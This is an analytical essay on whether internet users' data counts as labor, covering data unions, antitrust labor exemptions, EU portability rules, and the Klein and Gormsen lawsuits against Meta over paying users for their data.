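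The difficulty is showing that there is a labor dispute. Under the 1932 law the two sides need not be employer and employee, but they must be arguing about "terms or conditions of employment". In January 2025 the FTC, which shares responsibility for federal antitrust enforcement, took the view by a 3–2 vote that independent contractors such as gig workers can qualify when they bargain over compensation for their labor or their working conditions. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* opposed the policy, with the support of Melissa Holyoak, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman within a week. In July 2026 an online regulation tracker still listed the policy as adopted, in Digital Policy Alert's entry *Federal Trade Commission policy statement clarifying antitrust liability exemption for independent contractors*. The policy does not bind courts or prevent private plaintiffs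 from suing.

It is unclear how far the policy might extend to data. The Insights Association, a market-research trade group, complained in *FTC Promotes Unionization of Research Subjects* that the policy could cover anyone who receives an incentive to take part in a study. Research participants resemble internet users much more closely than delivery drivers do, because they supply information. But they already receive a reward for it, usually for a defined task, while Facebook's users would be striking to establish that they were owed one.

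Critics think the policy already goes too far. The Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* bases its case against it on the history of the labor statutes and on Supreme Court decisions that denied the exemption to independent sellers. In one of them, *Columbia River Packers Association v. Hinton* (1942), fishermen had organized to bargain with the companies that bought their catch. The Court held that this was a dispute over the sale of fish, not employment. Users who demand a price for their data resemble those fishermen, so the exemption might not cover them either.

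Even if the union qualified for the exemption, Facebook would not have to negotiate with it, because the exemption only protects against antitrust suits. The National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain with employees' unions, but Congress excluded independent contractors from it in 1947. The book also describes data labor as an international market, so a union would have to satisfy competition law in many countries. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow self-employed people to bargain collectively if they rely mainly on their own labor, which again raises the question of whether supplying data counts as labor.

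### Whether producing data is work

Li and colleagues define data labor as activities that produce "digital records useful for capital generation", whether or not the person is paid or aware of it. The definition may help organizers, but it is broad enough to include carrying a phone that reports its location. The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff, a prominent critic of tech platforms, argues that because nobody pays users, they are not laborers.

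Most people define work more narrowly than Li and colleagues do, as something that takes some effort and that other people are expected to make allowances for. Correcting a machine translation can be work in this sense even when it is unpaid, but looking up a bus timetable is not, although Google may learn something from the search. A lot of behavioral data come from activities like looking up a timetable.

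Supporters of data as labor make a stronger case when they start from the purpose of labor law. Congress justified the Norris-LaGuardia Act by stating that "the individual unorganized worker is commonly helpless" to obtain acceptable terms. A single user is in a similar position. If she leaves Facebook, she loses contact with her friends and the company loses almost nothing. She also accepts open-ended terms, and the company may find new uses for her data years later. Competition among platforms would help only partly, because each could still manage without her.

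Workers need wages to pay the rent, and few could hold several full-time jobs at once, whereas a user can supply data to any number of platforms. The bargaining-power argument gives Congress a reasonable basis for a new exemption for data unions, but it is much less likely to persuade a court that scrolling through Facebook already counts as employment under a 1932 law.

### Portability and labor law

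Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hoped that governments would help by giving users more control over their data. They pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided to a company, and to have the company send it directly to another company where that is technically feasible. The right does not cover what the company has inferred about them.

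Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms, including Google's and Meta's, to give users and anyone they authorize free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users provide or generate. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, creates similar rights over data from connected products such as cars. The Digital Markets Act also requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymized records of what people search for and click on. Google can charge a fair price for these records, but the law does not give users a share of it.

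As the authorized recipient, a data union could use these portability rules to collect a continuously updated copy of its members' data and sell it to other companies. The platform would still keep its own copy, so portability would help the union supply a rival but wouldn't help it withhold data from Facebook. To withhold data, members would have to stop using the service or use their separate rights to withdraw consent and demand deletion. Users also can't bring their friends with them when they move their data to another service.

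Labor law would need more change. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that it fits poorly when people produce data while consuming rather than as a dedicated activity. A minimum hourly wage, for instance, would require someone to decide which minutes on Instagram count as work. They call for rules that protect data workers from monopsony and preserve their flexibility, but leave the design to labor economists. They think competition, unions and government would all have to work together.

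### Bargaining over data so far

Activists founded the Datavakbond, a data union in the Netherlands, in 2018. It does not seem to have won payments from any platform or attracted nearly enough members for a strike. Reddit's volunteer moderators have had more success with collective action. Li and colleagues report that the moderators negotiated with the company for better moderation tools, though not for pay.

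The clearest case of collective bargaining over data comes from SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 American actors and other performers. It struck against the film and television studios for 118 days in 2023, partly over digital replicas made from scans and recordings. Under the resulting contract, a studio needs an actor's consent to create a replica of her for a production. If it uses the replica in scenes she would otherwise have performed, it must pay her for the days she would have worked. The contract did not secure payment for training AI on existing performances. The actors had advantages that an ordinary user bargaining over her clicks would lack. They already had a union, a recognized employment relationship and work that the studios could not easily replace, and a replica is recognizably one person's.

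### What each remedy would fix

The earlier example of two users with similar habits shows why the choice between a rival buyer and a union matters. In that example, a single platform could get both users' data, worth $12 to it, for about $4. Suppose several platforms compete for exclusive use of the data and bid the total up to $12. Each user is offered $6 and accepts, since refusing would save her only $2 worth of privacy. Competition removes the buyer's power and triples the payment, but the users still give up $20 worth of privacy for $12.

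A union representing both users would take the data externality into account and refuse any total payment below $20. If the data were worth $30 to the platform, the union could negotiate a payment between $20 and $30. If they were worth only $12, there would be no deal, which would be better for the members than selling at that price. The union could protect them this way only if both joined. If one stayed out and sold her data, the other would lose $8 worth of privacy, because the data also reveal information about her, and would receive no compensation.

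## Court tests and the wider dispute over Big Tech

Courts in California and London have had to consider whether Meta would have paid its users if it had faced more competition. In both cases, the users' main claim depends on what they would have received in the but-for world, the market as it would have been without the unlawful conduct. The cases rely on different economists and legal theories, and neither tests Posner and Weyl's argument as a whole.

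### Five dollars a month

In *Klein v. Meta*, which began in 2020, American users alleged that Facebook had misled people about how much data it collected, and that this kept rivals with better privacy from gaining ground. Their economist, Nicholas Economides of New York University, had to estimate the resulting harm in dollars. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert Witness' Opinions Cannot be the Basis for Finding Antitrust Injury* (2025), he reasoned that if users had known the truth, rivals could have attracted them by offering more privacy, and Facebook would have had to respond. Its service was already free, but Economides argued that competition could have pushed the price below zero. He concluded that Facebook would have kept collecting the same data and paid every user $5 a month.

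The proposed class was everyone in the United States who had used Facebook during the four years from December 2016, or about 220 million people according to WilmerHale (2025), the law firm that defended Meta. At $5 a month for 48 months, damages came to $240 per person and $52.8 billion in total. American antitrust law triples damages, so Meta faced a claim for $158.4 billion, compared with Facebook's worldwide net profit of about $86 billion from 2017 through 2020.

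Judge James Donato excluded Economides's opinion on January 24, 2025. He accepted that Economides was a qualified economist and that the theory of negative prices had support in the literature. He objected only that Economides had not shown why Facebook, under pressure from rivals, would pay users instead of improving its service. The users had no evidence that any social network had ever competed with cash, while Meta had plenty of evidence that these companies competed on quality. According to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims*, Meta's appeal papers give two examples. When Snapchat won users with Stories, its disappearing posts, Meta built its own version, and it answered TikTok's short videos with Reels.

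Economides also relied on four internal proposals at Meta to pay users. Two concerned data that Facebook could not or did not already collect through its social network. The third was a "data dividend" that Meta considered when Apple announced in 2020 that apps would have to ask permission before tracking people elsewhere. Only the fourth involved paying for personal information more generally, and Meta rejected it. Donato found this evidence far too little to support a monthly payment to every American user.

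That seems right, but the proposals still help explain the zero price. Meta mostly considered paying for data that it could not get for free or was about to lose. The platform in the earlier numerical example does the same when it can pay for additional units without paying for the hundred it already has. This suggests that users' ability to refuse may matter as much as the presence of a rival.

On appeal, the users argue that Donato confused the but-for world with the actual one, according to MLex's *Facebook users ask US appeals court to revive antitrust case against Meta* (2026). They have a point, because their theory predicts that a monopolist would not pay. The behavior of smaller companies is harder for them to explain, since Facebook's dominance did not stop Snapchat from offering money.

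A few other platforms have paid users, as Microsoft does with Bing. In 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. It gave users points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching and liking videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within weeks, after the European Commission raised concerns about addiction. Both companies rewarded activity, whereas Meta pointed out that Economides's $5 would also have gone to people who hardly used Facebook and never clicked on an advertisement.

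Without Economides's opinions, the users could not get their class certified, and in May 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an immediate appeal in *Klein, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The named plaintiffs could still pursue their own claims, for about $240 each according to PYMNTS, but they had to prove that Meta had harmed them. On September 29, 2025, seven weeks before the trial date, Donato granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. He wrote that the exclusion of Economides's opinions "guts plaintiffs' case", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge sides with Meta in antitrust action* (2025). The users filed their last written arguments on appeal in June 2026, when the Ninth Circuit had not yet set a hearing date.

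### An unfairly low price for data

British law gives users an easier starting point because the Competition Act directly prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair purchase or selling prices. American antitrust law does not forbid a monopolist from merely charging a high price or paying a low one, so the *Klein* plaintiffs had to show that Facebook's deception had harmed competition.

Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition law scholar, is suing Meta under that act on behalf of more than 46 million people who used Facebook in the UK between February 2016 and October 2023. Fountain Court's *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy* (2026) values the claim at about £3 billion, or about £64 per person. The claim covers only "off-Facebook data", which is what Meta learns about Facebook users from Instagram, Meta's other services, and other companies' websites and apps.

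The claim describes the same exchange in two ways: Meta charged too much for its social network by demanding this extra data, or it paid too little for the data by giving only the social network in return. The second is the buyer-power view. Lord Justice Green (2026) quotes both descriptions in full in *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen*. Lovdahl Gormsen's economist is Fiona Scott Morton of Yale, who also co-wrote the analysis of Google's buying power over publishers. In her report, excerpted in an earlier judgment by Green (2024) in *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen*, she writes that the argument "can be reframed in a monopsony context". However, the work she refers to is viewing advertisements, which Posner and Weyl count as consumption.

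Lovdahl Gormsen limits the claim to off-Facebook data, so she does not have to prove that a free social network is inadequate compensation for everything users provide. Scott Morton considers the bargain before 2014 fair. Users let Facebook record what they did on the site in exchange for using it. In 2014 Facebook began using data from other websites and apps to target advertisements, and in her view the service did not improve enough to justify the additional data use. Facebook had tried something similar in 2007 with Beacon, which it shut down two years later after protests. She takes this as a sign that Facebook could not impose such tracking while it still had serious competitors. Meta replies that a court must judge fairness by the whole service, which users value highly. In 2024 the Court of Appeal refused Meta permission to appeal on that ground, finding that comparing the bargain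 before and after 2014 does not ignore the rest of the service.

Germany's competition authority had already objected to the same practice in 2019, and the country's Federal Supreme Court sided with the authority. The German remedy, though, required Meta to get users' consent before combining their data, not to pay them.

Scott Morton estimates what the data are worth using Apple's 2021 tracking rule. Most iPhone users refused to be tracked, and Facebook estimated that this cost it about $10 billion for 2022. From this she estimates that off-Facebook tracking earned Facebook £2.99 billion in profit between 2016 and 2022. The estimate rises to £5.05 billion when based on a comparison of Facebook's revenue per user before and after 2014. The refusals also suggest that people dislike tracking, but we can't tell from them how much money would have changed people's minds, because Apple's prompt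 offered nothing for agreeing.

### How the Nash test would set a price

Scott Morton proposes to divide the value of the data with the Nash bargaining model, named after the mathematician John Nash. The model starts from what each side would have without a deal and then splits the gain from making one. If the data are worth v to Meta and cost the user c in lost privacy, the price is

p = c + β·(v − c)

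where β is the user's share of the gain. Suppose the data are worth $6 to Meta and cost the user $2 to give up. If they split the gain equally, the price is $4 and each is $2 better off. If the user gets only a quarter of the gain, the price is $3. A single buyer who could dictate terms would pay barely more than $2, while several buyers competing for exclusive use would bid the price up toward $6. The model's fair price lies between these, and the choice of β determines where.

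The result also depends on what happens if the user refuses. The $4 price applies if she can refuse tracking and keep her Facebook account, as Lovdahl Gormsen argues she could have done in a fair market. Suppose instead that refusing means losing Facebook, that Facebook is worth $10 to her, and that its other advertising just covers its costs. If Meta pays her p dollars, she gains 10 − 2 + p and Meta gains 6 − p. The two gains are equal when p is −1, so she would pay Meta $1 and also let it track her.

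Meta's conduct in the EU shows that this is a practical concern. In November 2023, under pressure from regulators to obtain proper consent for personalized advertising, Meta gave Europeans a choice between agreeing to it and paying at least €9.99 a month for a version without advertisements. It offered no payment to those who agreed. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had not offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data. Lovdahl Gormsen's argument for a payment relies on such an alternative.

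Treating the Nash price as a prediction of what competition would produce raises another difficulty. According to Meta's *Skeleton Argument of the Appellants* (2026), the model puts all of Facebook's UK users on one side of a single negotiation. That gives them roughly the bargaining power of a data labor union, which is more than individuals have when choosing among competing platforms.

### Damages without a but-for payment

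Meta's defense in London resembles the one that succeeded in California. Meta says that it would never have paid users and that no online attention platform does. Lovdahl Gormsen responded by adding a claim for user damages, set at what a reasonable person would have paid to use another's property or right. Lord Shaw illustrated the idea in a 1914 patent case with a man who takes a horse from a stable without permission. The man returns it unharmed, and perhaps better for the exercise, but still owes the owner the price of hiring it. Lovdahl Gormsen (2026) argues in *Respondent's Appeal Skeleton Argument* that Meta's defense "falls away" under this measure, because the negotiation is imaginary and serves only to value the data.

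Meta argued that the law reserves user damages for violations of property rights. It relied mainly on a 2008 decision in which victims of a vitamin cartel had tried to claim the cartel's profits. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument on July 29, 2026. Green pointed out that the vitamin buyers had not asked for user damages, and that English courts had since accepted them for misuse of private information. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court had also described a person's browsing history as a commercially valuable asset. Meta also argued that users had consented. Green called this argument an "extreme proposition", since the appeal assumed that Meta had obtained their consent unlawfully.

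The ruling only allows the claim to go to trial. The Competition Appeal Tribunal must still decide whether Meta was dominant, whether it treated users unfairly, whether user damages are available in such a case, and how much they would be. Green thought user damages might not be needed. If Meta gave users 50 units of value for data that would have fetched 90 in a competitive market, it underpaid them by 40. If it took 90 units for a service that would have cost them 50, it overcharged them by 40. A tribunal that worked out either figure to find abuse could also use it to calculate ordinary damages. The trial will start on October 2, 2028, a year later than planned, under the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order (Directions)* (2026).

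If the users win ordinary damages, the tribunal will have found that Meta would have given them something of value under fair conditions. They would also receive money if they won only user damages, but that would be much weaker evidence that market power explains the zero price, because Meta could owe user damages even if it would never have paid users in a competitive market.

### Whether users are underpaid, overcharged or well served

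Underpaying and overcharging raise different questions about market power, even though they look interchangeable in Green's example and may be so for calculating damages. A court that treats users as customers has to ask which other services they could use, while a court that treats them as suppliers has to ask who else would want their data and what those buyers would give for it.

Many critics think the platforms mainly harm privacy or quality, not users' income. On this view, a platform with weak rivals collects more data, shows more advertisements or lets its product deteriorate, and stronger competition would bring a better service. This fits Donato's finding about how social networks compete. Such harm is also harder to convert into damages, which helps to explain why the *Klein* plaintiffs asked for a monthly payment.

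The Google search case is the best support for this view. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The evidence included a 2020 Google study, which found that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. A company that can do this has power over its users, although the case was not about what Google paid them for their data.

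In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered the company to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026. The data sharing is meant to help rivals catch up, but the people whose searches produced the data get no payment. It may even reduce what rivals would offer users for their data, since rivals could get some of the same information from Google.

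In *FTC v. Meta*, Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025, finding that the market was competitive. The FTC had claimed that Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking" and could then show users more advertisements. Boasberg found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube, and that looking at posts from friends made up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram. The FTC has appealed, and MediaPost reported in June 2026 that the case was before the appeals court in Washington.

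Some economists had doubted the FTC's case on other grounds. In *Populist Antitrust*, Hazlett (2023) found the agency's theory of monopoly pricing for a free service unconvincing. Carlton, List and colleagues argue in *FTC v. Meta* that theory alone cannot show whether a merger leads to more advertisements, because the platform has to satisfy both users and advertisers. Carlton and List were expert witnesses for Meta.

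If Boasberg is right, at least three large companies now compete for the same people, and cash payments are still rare. This counts against the claim that a dominant buyer keeps the price at zero. Cultural monopsony, payment in kind and the fact that data are non-rival are all compatible with such competition. But Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, so his ruling does not settle how much power Facebook had between 2016 and 2020, the years at issue in *Klein*.

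### Posner's later work

In their 2018 article on labor markets, Posner, Suresh Naidu and Weyl proposed that officials examine whether a merger would let employers hold down wages, much as they already examined whether it would raise prices. Posner extended the argument in *How Antitrust Failed Workers* (2021), where he criticizes courts and regulators for neglecting employers' power. This concern reached federal policy in the 2023 merger guidelines, under which officials should consider competition for "workers, creators, suppliers, or other providers". The wording is broad enough to include people who supply data, although it does not mention them.

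Monopsony claims are easier to make against employers because employers already pay wages. A court can compare pay before and after a merger, or between towns with many employers and towns with few. The *Klein* plaintiffs had no such comparison, and Economides had to argue for a payment that no American social network had ever made to its users in general.

Posner returned to the technology companies in a 2024 column on AI and stressed the dangers of concentration and collusion. The column does not mention paying users for their data, although one of the main arguments for doing so in 2018 was that the data was becoming more valuable for AI.
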